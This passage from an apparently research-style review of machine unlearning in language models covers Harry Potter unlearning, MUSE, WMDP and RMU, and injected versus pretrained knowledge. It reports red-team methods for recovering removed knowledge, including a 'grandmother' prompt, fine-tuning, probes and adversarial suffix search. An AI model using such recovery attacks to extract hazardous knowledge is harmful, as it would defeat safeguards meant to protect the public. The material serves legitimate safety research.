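The reinforced model was much less effective without the dictionary and failed even on basic prompts, such as the one about Harry's best friends. The dictionary therefore accounted for most of the forgetting, while the reinforced model reduced the unintended damage.

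Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. When asked to list famous fictional schools, the unlearned model still included Hogwarts, and it could also supply "Mudblood", the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. They described all the leaks they found as Wikipedia-level knowledge that someone could have without reading the novels.

### Why distinctive names make fiction easier

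Eldan and Russinovich warn that their method is likely to have limitations with non-fiction and textbooks. They think the many unusual names and expressions in the Harry Potter books may have helped the method work. Non-fiction has fewer of these, and it often conveys ideas, concepts or cultural perspectives. They are unsure whether their method could remove such abstract content, and expect that it would have to be adapted.

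Invented names mark where the model is using knowledge of the books, since a word like "Quidditch" rarely appears in other contexts. They are also safe to replace, because a sentence about "Skyball" is still good English and the change teaches the model nothing false about real sports.

The approach can also be used for real people, because their names can be replaced too. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) applies it to Wilhelm Wattenbach. To find out what a model would predict about his birth without knowledge of him, the researchers replace his name with that of a lesser-known person, such as Paul Marston, and record the model's predictions.

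A laboratory technique has no obvious equivalent. In a manual on separating cells from a liquid, the steps might be to spin the tube, pour off the liquid and mix the cells into a fresh solution. None of these words is unique to that manual. A dictionary that replaced "spin" with "shake" would teach the model an error about every procedure that uses a centrifuge. A model that had never seen the manual would also make much the same predictions as the original model, because it would have learned about centrifuges from many other texts. Fine-tuning on these generic predictions would therefore remove almost nothing.

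Every pathogen and toxin has a name, and replacing those names might weaken the link between a microbe and the facts specific to it. But if the new name is that of a harmless relative, the model will probably predict many of the same steps for growing it, so most of the practical method would remain.

The reinforced model could still work without distinctive names, but that part of the method did little on its own. For texts that GPT-4 does not know, Eldan and Russinovich suggest finding the anchor terms by counting how often short phrases occur, which again depends on unusual wording. *OBLIVIATE* uses their method as one of six baselines for removing the Harry Potter books, but not as a baseline for WMDP.

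### What the released model still knew

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined the released model most thoroughly, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They first repeated the familiarity test and found a score 77% lower than the original model's, a smaller drop than the 98% implied by Eldan and Russinovich's own figures. The unlearned model also scored below the original when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, but the original did so badly in those languages that the comparison is weak evidence.

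Other prompts recovered some of the lost familiarity. The score rose modestly when a user claimed to be forgetting stories that a grandmother used to read aloud, and it also rose when the prompt included a summary of the series or the first few lines of the first book. Fine-tuning raised it more. After training on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 10% of the series, the unlearned model came close to the original model's starting score. Some of that gain must be new learning, but probably not all of it, because the test covered the whole series and the training text came from only three books.

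Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity test overstated how well the method worked, because a model scores high on it only by writing words specific to Harry Potter, which the fine-tuning discouraged. They used GPT-4 to create 1,239 trivia questions. In one version, the model chose between two answers by replying "A" or "B", so it didn't have to write any name. The wrong answer was sometimes absurd (Garfield as the name of Harry's owl) and sometimes plausible (Errol, another owl in the books). The gap between the original and unlearned models was much smaller than on the familiarity test, and the unlearned model did slightly better on questions that asked for a short written answer.

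The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations. The probes worked equally well on both models for the easy questions. They were somewhat less accurate on the unlearned model for the hard questions, but still more accurate than the original model's own answers. Much of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the network.

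The unlearning had more effect than a simple instruction. When Lynch and colleagues told the original model to behave as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, its familiarity score fell but stayed above the unlearned model's.

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, found leaks with much less effort. Before reading all of Eldan and Russinovich's paper, Shostack ran the released model on a 2019 desktop computer and tried ten prompts. Two answers mentioned the Harry Potter series by name, and two others came close, including one with a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". These results refute the claim that the model's ability to recall Harry Potter was effectively gone, though ten prompts without a comparison model cannot show how much it remembered.

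The model correctly explained that a "muggle" is a person without magical powers, but attributed the Harry Potter series to Terry Pratchett. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that the same model, given a prompt that did not name the series, described the rules of Quidditch and named one of its balls, the Quaffle, but placed the sport in Pratchett's Discworld. Fine-tuning had trained the model to separate Harry Potter's name from the things associated with it, and these answers suggest that it did so while leaving the model's knowledge of many of those things intact.

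The model also lost facts it could have kept. When asked to review *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, it attributed the book to "Mark P. Swift" and described Harry as a young detective. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) classifies this as over-unlearning.

### Harry Potter outside the books

It is hard to say which of these answers are failures, because people who have never read the novels also know what a muggle is. A model trained without the books would still have been trained on reviews, film news and fan pages. An unlearned model should therefore be able to define the word if the aim is to imitate such a model, but not if the aim is to remove the whole fictional world. Eldan and Russinovich state the first, narrower aim, but their training text included encyclopaedia-style entries as well as the novels. They acknowledge that the method may also remove knowledge of the Wikipedia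 article, and suggest teaching it to the model again. *LUME*, another unlearning benchmark, avoids the overlap with other sources by using synthetic short novels.

The Harry Potter novels may not be the best text for making a model forget their story. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that synthetic textbook chapters about the series, written in several steps to make them more varied, consistently worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the books. One plausible reason is that a textbook states facts about the story directly and fits more of them on a page than dialogue does.

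Lynch and colleagues found that the model that had unlearned Harry Potter had also lost familiarity with the related subjects of English mythology and the production of the films. None of the benchmarks that Eldan and Russinovich used would have detected this. Because fiction is connected to other knowledge in this way, it is a more realistic test than the invented author profiles in TOFU. Still, few useful skills depend on knowing the rules of Quidditch, so a developer could accept broad removal here more easily than in microbiology.

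A true reference model would establish what a model should know without the books. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) built one on a small scale. It trained a model with a billion parameters on web text and all seven books, and another of the same size on the web text alone, using only 3.8 billion tokens. When prompted with the opening of the first novel, the model trained on the books produced the right names in nearly incoherent sentences. Researchers cannot learn much from such a small model about removing detailed knowledge from a capable one.

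### News articles and novels in MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, obtained a reference model by the same shortcut as TOFU: they taught a model real texts by fine-tuning. The benchmark has two tasks:

| Task | To forget | To keep | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | BBC articles from after August 2023 (0.8 million tokens) | Other BBC articles from the same period (1.6 million tokens) | Llama-2-7B |
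| Books | Harry Potter novels (1.1 million tokens) | Pages from the Harry Potter FanWiki, a fan encyclopaedia (0.5 million tokens) | ICLM-7B |

Llama-2-7B came out before the articles did, and ICLM-7B's pretraining data did not include the novels. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five passes on the texts to forget and the texts to keep, and fine-tuned the reference model only on the texts to keep. Shkabrii and colleagues note that the forget set for the Books task contains four of the seven novels.

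The knowledge in the Books task is therefore partly injected. Fine-tuning supplied the text of the novels, but ICLM-7B's pretraining data probably already covered the characters and the plot. The fine-tuned model also memorized the text unusually well. Given the start of a passage, it continued almost word for word, with an overlap of 99.8 out of 100, compared with 58.4 in the News task.

The Books task is demanding because the model has to forget the novels while retaining an encyclopaedia about the same characters and spells, so the forget and retain sets overlap heavily in subject matter. The questions about the novels reduce this overlap somewhat, because GPT-4 wrote them to be answerable only from a specific passage. One example is a question about what Aunt Petunia tells her son about the frying pan.

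MUSE tests six properties. Three matter to the owner of the data, who does not want the model to reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that the text was in the training data. The other three matter to the company running the model, which wants to preserve other knowledge, remove large amounts of text, and handle a series of removal requests.

To test whether the model reveals its training data, Lee and colleagues use an attack that tries to tell forgotten texts from similar texts the model never saw. They measure the attack's success by its AUC, which is about 0.5 for random guessing, and compare it with the same attack on the reference model:

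$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}$$

A value near zero means the forgotten texts look as unfamiliar to the unlearned model as to the reference model. A large negative value means they still look familiar, and a large positive value means they look stranger than text the model was never trained on, which also makes them identifiable. In the Books task, all eight methods were at least 24% away from zero.

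The scores below are from the Books task and measure overlap with the correct text or answer, from 0 to 100. An ideal method would match the reference model in every column.

| Model | Continuing the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about the FanWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Reference model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
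| Gradient ascent with KL term | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO with KL term | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Who's Harry Potter (simplified) | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

The reference model scores 28.9 on questions about novels it was never trained on, and the reference model for the News task scores 33.1 on articles it was never trained on. Lucky guesses and shared words may account for much of both scores, so the first score may not show that the model learned the story elsewhere.

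Every method that brought the score for questions about the novels down to the reference level seriously damaged the model's knowledge of the FanWiki. NPO with a KL term did the least damage, but it still reduced the FanWiki score by a third. Lee and colleagues also found, using the News texts, that retained knowledge declined further as the forget set grew or as more unlearning requests were applied in sequence.

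The last row tests only part of Eldan and Russinovich's method, so it is not a fair test of the whole. Lee and colleagues compared the model with a reinforced model as it generated its answer, but left out the dictionary and the fine-tuning on substituted predictions. Their version almost stopped the model from reciting the novels but barely affected its answers to questions about them. This fits Eldan and Russinovich's finding that the reinforced model has little effect without the dictionary.

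Later methods also remove wording more easily than facts. In the News task, Shkabrii and colleagues report that PINT reduced word-for-word recall to the reference level while keeping 91% of the original utility, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU. On questions about the facts in the articles, every method they tested reduced utility by at least a third before the model's answers were as poor as the reference model's. A publisher might be satisfied if a model could no longer recite an article, but removing only the wording of hazardous knowledge does little good, because an attacker can use the facts in any words.

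## The case for testing on real dual-use science

Stand-ins are convenient because they are isolated from other knowledge, and some researchers object to them for the same reason. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023) argued for removing dangerous abilities from language models, and a commenter, Gabe M, suggested practising on fiction. A fictional world has its own rules and clear boundaries with the rest of the training text, whereas physics feeds into many other subjects. scasper replied that this feature "might also be a bug". Unlearning that makes people safer would probably involve expert subjects such as biotechnology, and researchers would need to know whether removing biotechnology also removed mathematics and physics.

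### The objection in three premises

The full argument rests on three claims:

1. Stand-in knowledge has weak links to the rest of what a model knows.
2. Stronger links make removal more costly.
3. Weapons-relevant knowledge has strong links to general expertise.

Let $e$ be the entanglement of a target, and $C(f,e)$ the retention cost of reaching a level of forgetting $f$. If all three claims hold, then

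$$C(f,e_{\text{hazard}})>C(f,e_{\text{stand-in}})$$

An unlearning method that does little damage when it removes knowledge of invented authors would do more when it removes knowledge of pathogens, so its results on the invented authors would overstate how well it works. It is an open question how much more damage it would do, and the extra damage might be tolerable. The method that does best on stand-ins might still do best on hazardous knowledge.

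In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) combine the first two claims, about how isolated a fact is and how the model learned it. They discuss models that process both images and text, and describe synthetic facts taught by fine-tuning as relatively isolated. Pretrained knowledge, they write, may be deeply entangled with other useful knowledge and therefore harder to remove, so strong results on synthetic facts need not carry over to it.

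Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the claim about general expertise in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge from different fields. A model might therefore rebuild a dangerous capability from the harmless knowledge it keeps after unlearning. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a deletion request concerns specific, identifiable data.

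Another commenter on scasper's post, aog, had similarly argued in 2023 that a model might learn to advise on weapons from ordinary textbooks on biology and computer science, none of them dangerous alone. *RUBY* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the BLUR benchmark, gives an example of a question that fits neither the forget set nor the retain set. A patient may ask whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines, but the active ingredient in Botox is a toxin that could also serve as a weapon.

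The argument fails if any of the three claims is false, but the consequences depend on which one. Some stand-ins may have strong links, such as the contracts in PISTOL that share companies, or the Harry Potter novels and the fan encyclopaedia in MUSE. Researchers could then keep using harmless material, provided they chose it well. If stronger links do not make knowledge harder to remove, the isolation of invented authors is no reason to distrust results on them.

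The dangerous part of biology could also be a small cluster that a method can remove cleanly. If so, an isolated stand-in is a fair model of it. Gabe M was somewhat optimistic about this, reasoning that the harmful material is a small subset of each field, but added that it depends on how dual-use general knowledge is.

### How WMDP approximates hazardous knowledge

A direct response to the objection is to measure the damage on weapons-relevant science. Li and colleagues designed WMDP for this purpose, at a cost of more than $200,000. The first release had 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. The design and scores below come from the later version, which has 3,668 questions and replaces CUT with RMU. Its questions cover biosecurity (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408), and each has four possible answers.

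Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard, marked by colour:

- Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as the function of mitochondria or the fact that ransomware is a type of malware.
- Yellow is specialised knowledge close to a hazard, such as expert-level virology.
- Red is the hazard itself, such as instructions for a biological weapon or the ability to attack a power grid.

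WMDP tests only yellow knowledge. The plan is to remove it so that the model also loses red knowledge, while keeping as much green knowledge as possible.

Each question should concern a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something hazardous. In biology, a question may cover published research that someone would need to understand before attempting something more dangerous. In chemistry, a single topic can contain both mild and very sensitive questions, and the writers chose ones near the boundary. For cyberweapons, they concentrated on components with mainly offensive uses. They mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, because removing it could harm legitimate users.

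Academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions that the attacker might face. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality, and the team immediately removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers helped check the collection against US export controls.

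Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge needed for misuse. But a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

Unlike TOFU's designers, Li and colleagues assume that a method has no access to the test questions, because a developer needs to remove a whole area of hazardous knowledge from limited examples. For biology, their forget corpus consists of scientific papers, including those that the question writers used. A method therefore has to generalise from a paper to questions about it, but not necessarily to facts absent from the corpus. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each one from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and kept those that scored at least 9.

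Keeping the questions out of the training data does not stop researchers from fitting a method to them. Thaker and colleagues examined ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise hazardous questions and then corrupts the model's input. ECO's developers had trained the classifier on the questions instead of the forget corpus. The classifier had learned to detect the word "college" in a standard introductory phrase, which appeared with many of the harmless questions but none of the WMDP ones. When Thaker and colleagues removed the phrase, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

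### What RMU removed in 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. Its predecessor, CUT, steered activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to represent a novice. Further experiments showed that CUT's benefit came from making the activations larger, so RMU uses a random direction.

They measured retention with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school, college and professional subjects. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after unlearning. Random guessing would score 25%.

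| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
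| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

This was a large improvement in 2024. Of the three older methods Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, SCRUB removed the most biology knowledge, but it left biology accuracy at 43.8% and reduced the MMLU score to 51.2%. They suggest SCRUB may have done badly because it needs most of the training examples behind the target knowledge, which they did not have.

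Damage to neighbouring subjects barely shows in the overall MMLU score. If all 57 subjects counted equally, Zephyr-7B's loss in virology would lower the average by less than half a point. Yet Zephyr-7B lost 84% of its above-chance accuracy on the hazardous biology questions and 97% in introductory virology. Yi-34B also lost a larger share in virology than on the hazardous questions. Only Mixtral-8x7B kept a substantial part of its above-chance accuracy in virology, losing 63% there and 82% on the hazardous questions. In college biology, Zephyr-7B lost only about 11%.

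RMU also resisted some attempts to recover the knowledge. Linear probes on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing, whereas Lynch and colleagues' probes had recovered much of the Harry Potter knowledge. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for text that would make Yi-34B answer one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500. However, fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget corpus restored the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore present RMU as protection for models that a company runs on its own servers, where the company can apply unlearning after any other training.

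Later methods have better overall scores. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects Zephyr-7B's activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. The model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. A small drop in the MMLU average can still hide a large drop on its computer security questions.

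### Why virology disappeared with the target

The objection to stand-ins predicts this loss of virology knowledge. But the experiment does not show that entanglement caused it, because Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set, and general encyclopaedia articles probably do little to protect virology. They say that, with Wikitext, RMU cannot determine exactly what to remove and what to keep.

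The WMDP Benchmark also collected retain sets from general biology and computing, but found that RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, because similar text risked teaching the model the removed knowledge again. This is indirect evidence of entanglement, since ordinary biology papers could hardly restore hazardous knowledge unless the two had something in common.

Those specialised retain sets might not have prevented the damage to virology knowledge anyway. For biology, Li and colleagues used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of the WMDP questions, which probably removed much of the virology. For computing, they searched for material on subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development, none of which is computer security. Both sets therefore seem to give better coverage of the subjects that RMU already preserved than of those it damaged.

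Kim and colleagues use retain corpora close in content to the forget corpora. They point out that retaining general text may favour performance on general tests such as MMLU, while retaining closely related text requires a method to separate hazardous knowledge from related harmless knowledge. To find out how much of the virology loss comes from entanglement, an experimenter would have to keep the model, method and forget set fixed and add ordinary virology to the retain set. If the model then kept its virology knowledge at the same level of forgetting, the choice of retain text would explain the loss better than entanglement.

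The test may also be partly responsible. Thaker and colleagues argue that if some retain questions depend on the material to be removed, successful unlearning should lower the score on them. Some MMLU virology questions may fall within the yellow level, in which case unlearning was partly meant to remove the ability to answer them.

There is some evidence that WMDP and MMLU questions can be told apart. Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier on half of the questions to act as a filter. With the filter, accuracy on the other half was 31.7% for WMDP biology and 49.4% for virology, compared with 31.2% and 25.9% for RMU. This is weak evidence against entanglement, because a filter leaves the model's knowledge unchanged and may rely on the style of a question, as ECO's classifier did.

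Harmless subjects can show the same pattern. scasper had suggested a grid of textbooks and exams, in which a model would unlearn each textbook and then take every exam. Li and colleagues ran something close to a small part of that grid. They used openly licensed textbooks to remove physics, law or economics from Zephyr-7B, then tested a related subject that the model should have kept:

| Subject removed | Accuracy on that subject | Related subject | Accuracy on related subject | All of MMLU |
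|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |

Removing law from the model eliminated about three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy in jurisprudence, while removing economics eliminated only about a fifth in econometrics. Removing a subject can therefore severely damage a neighbouring one even outside weapons-relevant science. The result also counts against the claim that stand-ins are necessarily isolated from related knowledge, because law is harmless and the model learned it in pretraining.

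The college biology that RMU preserved is also less secure than its score suggests. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19, a term that appears often in the forget corpus. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the altered questions. After RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30% in college biology and by 28% across MMLU, to around the level of guessing. A variant of RMU with extra adversarial training did even worse.

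This suggests that RMU makes the model react to signs of a hazardous topic and handle the rest of the prompt worse as a result. Barez and colleagues cite a similar finding that much of the effect of such methods comes from injecting noise when the context looks harmful. A biology student who mentions a virus in passing could therefore lose access to knowledge that the standard test counts as retained.

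### Leaving chemistry in place

Li and colleagues wrote 408 chemistry questions but did not try to remove the knowledge behind them. They considered the questions useful for measuring hazards, but were less certain that the safety benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. They report no experiment on this, so the decision reflects their expectation rather than a measured loss. Their concern is understandable, since they classify 127 of the questions, nearly a third, as general knowledge of the materials and their properties.

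Removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge with RMU had little effect on chemistry. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the chemistry questions stayed at 45.8%, Mixtral-8x7B's fell by half a percentage point, and Yi-34B's fell from 58.6% to 55.4%. RMU's damage was therefore concentrated in subjects close to the ones it targeted.

In the other two fields, too, some knowledge is probably more closely tied to general expertise than the rest. Li and colleagues think that most cybersecurity knowledge serves defenders as well as attackers, whereas some biological knowledge is mainly offensive. For example, a model could forget the history of weapons programmes with little effect on vaccine research. Li and colleagues conclude that the biology questions may be the most useful part of WMDP for unlearning. But these also include 228 questions on viral vectors, which matter for gene therapy. They judged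 that the general public would gain little from this information, but a developer serving medical researchers might reasonably disagree.

For such cases Li and colleagues propose structured access, in which ordinary users get the unlearned model and approved professionals get the original. This limits how many people are affected by the loss of useful knowledge, though it does not make unlearning more precise. The company has to verify who its customers are and what they intend to do. The ordinary version also still has a problem that Barez and colleagues warn about, which is that a model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect and avoid them in its own work.

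### WMDP as a stand-in for the red level

WMDP is also a stand-in, though it is much closer to its target than TOFU or Harry Potter. Developers ultimately want to remove red knowledge, but WMDP measures yellow knowledge instead. Its usefulness depends on how well the yellow questions track the red hazards and on how much green material was included by mistake.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a human review of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions in which 20, about 16%, were judged not to test dangerous knowledge. A precise unlearning method should leave those answers intact, so the ideal score is higher than the 25% expected from guessing. If Gemma 2 9B kept its original accuracy of 58% on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score about 30%. The same calculation gives about 28% for Zephyr-7B, which starts from 44%. A model that answered all the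 harmless questions correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 37%. A method that pushes the score down to 25% may have removed too much, although most papers would report this as a better result.

*Token Buncher* (2025) makes a similar criticism of WMDP as a whole, describing a significant portion of it as benign specialised knowledge. Its example is a question about a method for screening DNA orders, which helps prevent attacks. It also notes that safety classifiers would generally not treat the questions as harmful, because students and defenders have good reasons to ask them. The paper therefore rewrites the questions with an explicitly malicious purpose. The rewritten questions help test whether a model will assist an attacker, but they require the same facts as the originals, so they cannot solve the problem of separating hazardous knowledge from benign knowledge.

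WMDP's multiple-choice format is a further limitation. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* describes WMDP as a test of higher-level reasoning, whereas TOFU tests memorised associations. Li and colleagues are more cautious, because many of their biology questions come from open-access papers that the models probably saw in training. A model that memorised a fact may therefore do as well as one that understands the subject. The questions also do not test whether a model can guide someone through a long project. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

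### The check on 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues tried to test the step from yellow to red. They measured Zephyr-7B's accuracy, before and after RMU, on the 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Both times, it was similar to the model's accuracy on the public biology questions. This is evidence against one serious worry, that unlearning might remove the milder material WMDP tests while leaving more sensitive facts in place.

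The evidence is limited to one model, one method and one field. The withheld questions came from the same writing process as the public ones and may draw on the same papers, so they do not show whether RMU affects knowledge of hazards that the writers never considered. The sample is also small, with 122 questions and an accuracy of about 31%, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly ±8 percentage points. Because the questions test only knowledge, the results do not establish that the model has become less able to help with an actual attack. The claim in the first release's summary that unlearning the public material successfully removes the model's knowledge of the private questions is too strong, because RMU may only have suppressed that knowledge.

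The check also doesn't measure precision. A method that destroyed everything a model knew about viruses would pass it easily, and RMU came close to doing that on Zephyr-7B. RMU's good result on the withheld questions and its bad result on virology may both come from its effect on a broad region of related knowledge. A more precise method might preserve virology but miss some of the sensitive facts, so it would also need to pass the check, which outside researchers cannot run themselves.

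## Whether injected facts are easier to remove than facts from pretraining

Critics of stand-ins assume that these targets are weakly linked to the rest of what a model knows. They usually reason that the model learned about invented people last, in a short round of fine-tuning, so an unlearning algorithm can undo that round without disturbing much else. Several research groups have tested this by using the same methods to remove injected facts and facts from pretraining. Some of their experiments measure how quickly the target facts disappear, while others measure how much other knowledge the model loses. Only the second kind can show whether tests on stand-ins understate how much other knowledge is lost when real hazardous knowledge is removed.

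### Removing one person and testing the others

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tried to remove everything a model knows about one person. They injected facts about TOFU's invented authors into Llama2-7B-Base and chose 20 of those authors as targets. For comparison, they also chose 20 celebrities the model already knew from pretraining. Each target had 20 questions, and the model could answer all the questions about the celebrities.

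The team removed facts about one person at a time using five methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation, NPO with a retain term, and preference optimisation. The last of these trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the true answer.

When the target was a celebrity, the model's knowledge of other people followed the same trend as its general knowledge under all five methods. But gradient difference, KL minimisation and preference optimisation, when used to remove an invented author, harmed knowledge of the other invented authors more than older knowledge. Ma and colleagues conclude that injected knowledge is more fragile.

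They also published detailed scores for the chat version of the model. The table shows the overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 1, averaged over 20 runs that each removed one invented author:

| Method | Other invented authors | Trivia | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gradient difference | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
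| KL minimisation | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The model still gave the correct answers about the other authors an average probability of 0.72, so the score of 0.08 does not mean that it had lost its knowledge of them. Instead, it had presumably learned to refuse almost any question about an invented author.

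The retain set may explain part of the pattern. It contained only trivia that the model knew from pretraining, so it did little to protect knowledge of the other invented authors. But gradient ascent uses no retain set, and in the chat model it also damaged knowledge of those authors the most. TOFU's shared template is another possible cause, because the other authors resemble the target more closely than any trivia question does.

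Whatever the cause, these results support only part of the critics' assumption. An invented author in TOFU seems to have weak links to what the model learned in pretraining but strong links to the other invented authors, so a test that includes those other authors can be demanding.

Ma and colleagues also found that unlearning worked much better when the forget set contained the exact training questions. NPO reached an average forget quality of 0.53 with the 20 original questions about an author, but only 0.09 with 20 questions the model had generated about the same author. Since experimenters usually have the original training text only for injected facts, this advantage may explain some of the apparent ease of removing them.

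### Real and synthetic faces and landmarks

Chew and colleagues compared injected facts with facts from pretraining in models that take images as well as text. Their benchmark, GEMMU, pairs real faces with invented people from CLEAR, and real landmarks with fictitious ones such as "Scarlet Whispers Abbey". The models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, had learned the real faces and landmarks in pretraining, and the researchers injected the invented ones by fine-tuning. They then ran NPO with the same settings on both kinds and recorded the score on the forget set after each pass, as a share of its starting value.

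In both models, the score for injected knowledge fell sharply within the first pass, while the score for pretrained knowledge fell much more slowly. The difference was still present but smaller when averaged over eight methods, because some methods removed almost no knowledge and others ruined the model.

This is good evidence that the injected facts disappeared sooner. The researchers had chosen the settings using only the real material, so the tuning should not have favoured the synthetic material. But the curves cover only the forget set, so they do not show whether forgetting an invented face damaged the model's other knowledge less than forgetting a real one did.

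Another difficulty is that Chew and colleagues based the curves on questions with pictures, and a model may stop recognising a face but retain everything it learned about the person. On the real material, RMU cut Qwen3-VL's multiple-choice accuracy from 89% to 2% when the question included a picture, but only from 86% to 84% when it named the subject in words. NPO reduced both scores, so this problem affects the eight-method average more than the main result.

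### A proposition about retention cost

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that pretrained knowledge costs more to remove. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the original model, before any injection. Let $s_{\text{target}}(\theta)$ be a model's score on the facts to remove and $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta)$ its score on the facts to keep. Forgetting succeeds when the target score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. For knowledge that the original model already has, the required amount of forgetting is

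$$\gamma=s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0)-\tau>0$$

Proposition 1 has two parts. For injected knowledge, fine-tuning has added some change $\Delta$ to the original weights. Subtracting $\Delta$ restores the original model, which never knew the target, so the retention cost relative to that model is zero. For pretrained knowledge, let $C$ be the retention cost, measured as the drop in $s_{\text{heldout}}$ from the original model to the unlearned one. Any successful unlearned model near the original then has a positive cost of at least

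$$C_{\min}=\frac{\mu}{2}\Big(\frac{\gamma}{K}\Big)^2-\varepsilon_0\,\frac{\gamma}{K}$$

Each constant comes from an assumption about how scores respond when the weights move:

- $K$ is the most that the target score can change per unit of distance. The weights therefore have to move at least $\gamma/K$.
- $\varepsilon_0$ limits how fast the held-out score can improve as the weights start to move. It is small if pretraining has left little room for improvement.
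- $\mu$ sets the size of a penalty. After a move of distance $d$, the held-out score must be at least $\mu d^2/2$ below what its initial slope would predict.

Moving a distance $d$ therefore raises the loss by at least $\mu d^2/2-\varepsilon_0 d$. Substituting the smallest permitted distance, $d=\gamma/K$, gives the bound. The result also requires $\gamma>2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, since otherwise the possible improvement $\varepsilon_0 d$ could cancel the penalty $\mu d^2/2$.

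Suppose $K=1$, $\mu=1$, $\varepsilon_0=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.4$. The weights must move at least 0.4. At that distance, the penalty is 0.4²/2 = 0.08 and the largest possible improvement is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so retention worsens by at least 0.06. The bound is positive only if the required forgetting exceeds 0.1. If $K$ were 2, a move of 0.2 could be enough, and that minimum would fall from 0.06 to 0.01.

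Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes the injected facts, but it also removes any that the model has to keep. In TOFU, the model has to keep what it learned about at least 180 invented authors, and the old weights contain none of it. A developer who still had the old weights and needed nothing from the fine-tuning could use them instead of an unlearning algorithm.

Unlearning methods also may not undo the changes that fine-tuning made. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model's activations before and after unlearning. They stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. The paper concludes that the method changed how the model produces its answer and left the deeper encoding of the knowledge largely intact.

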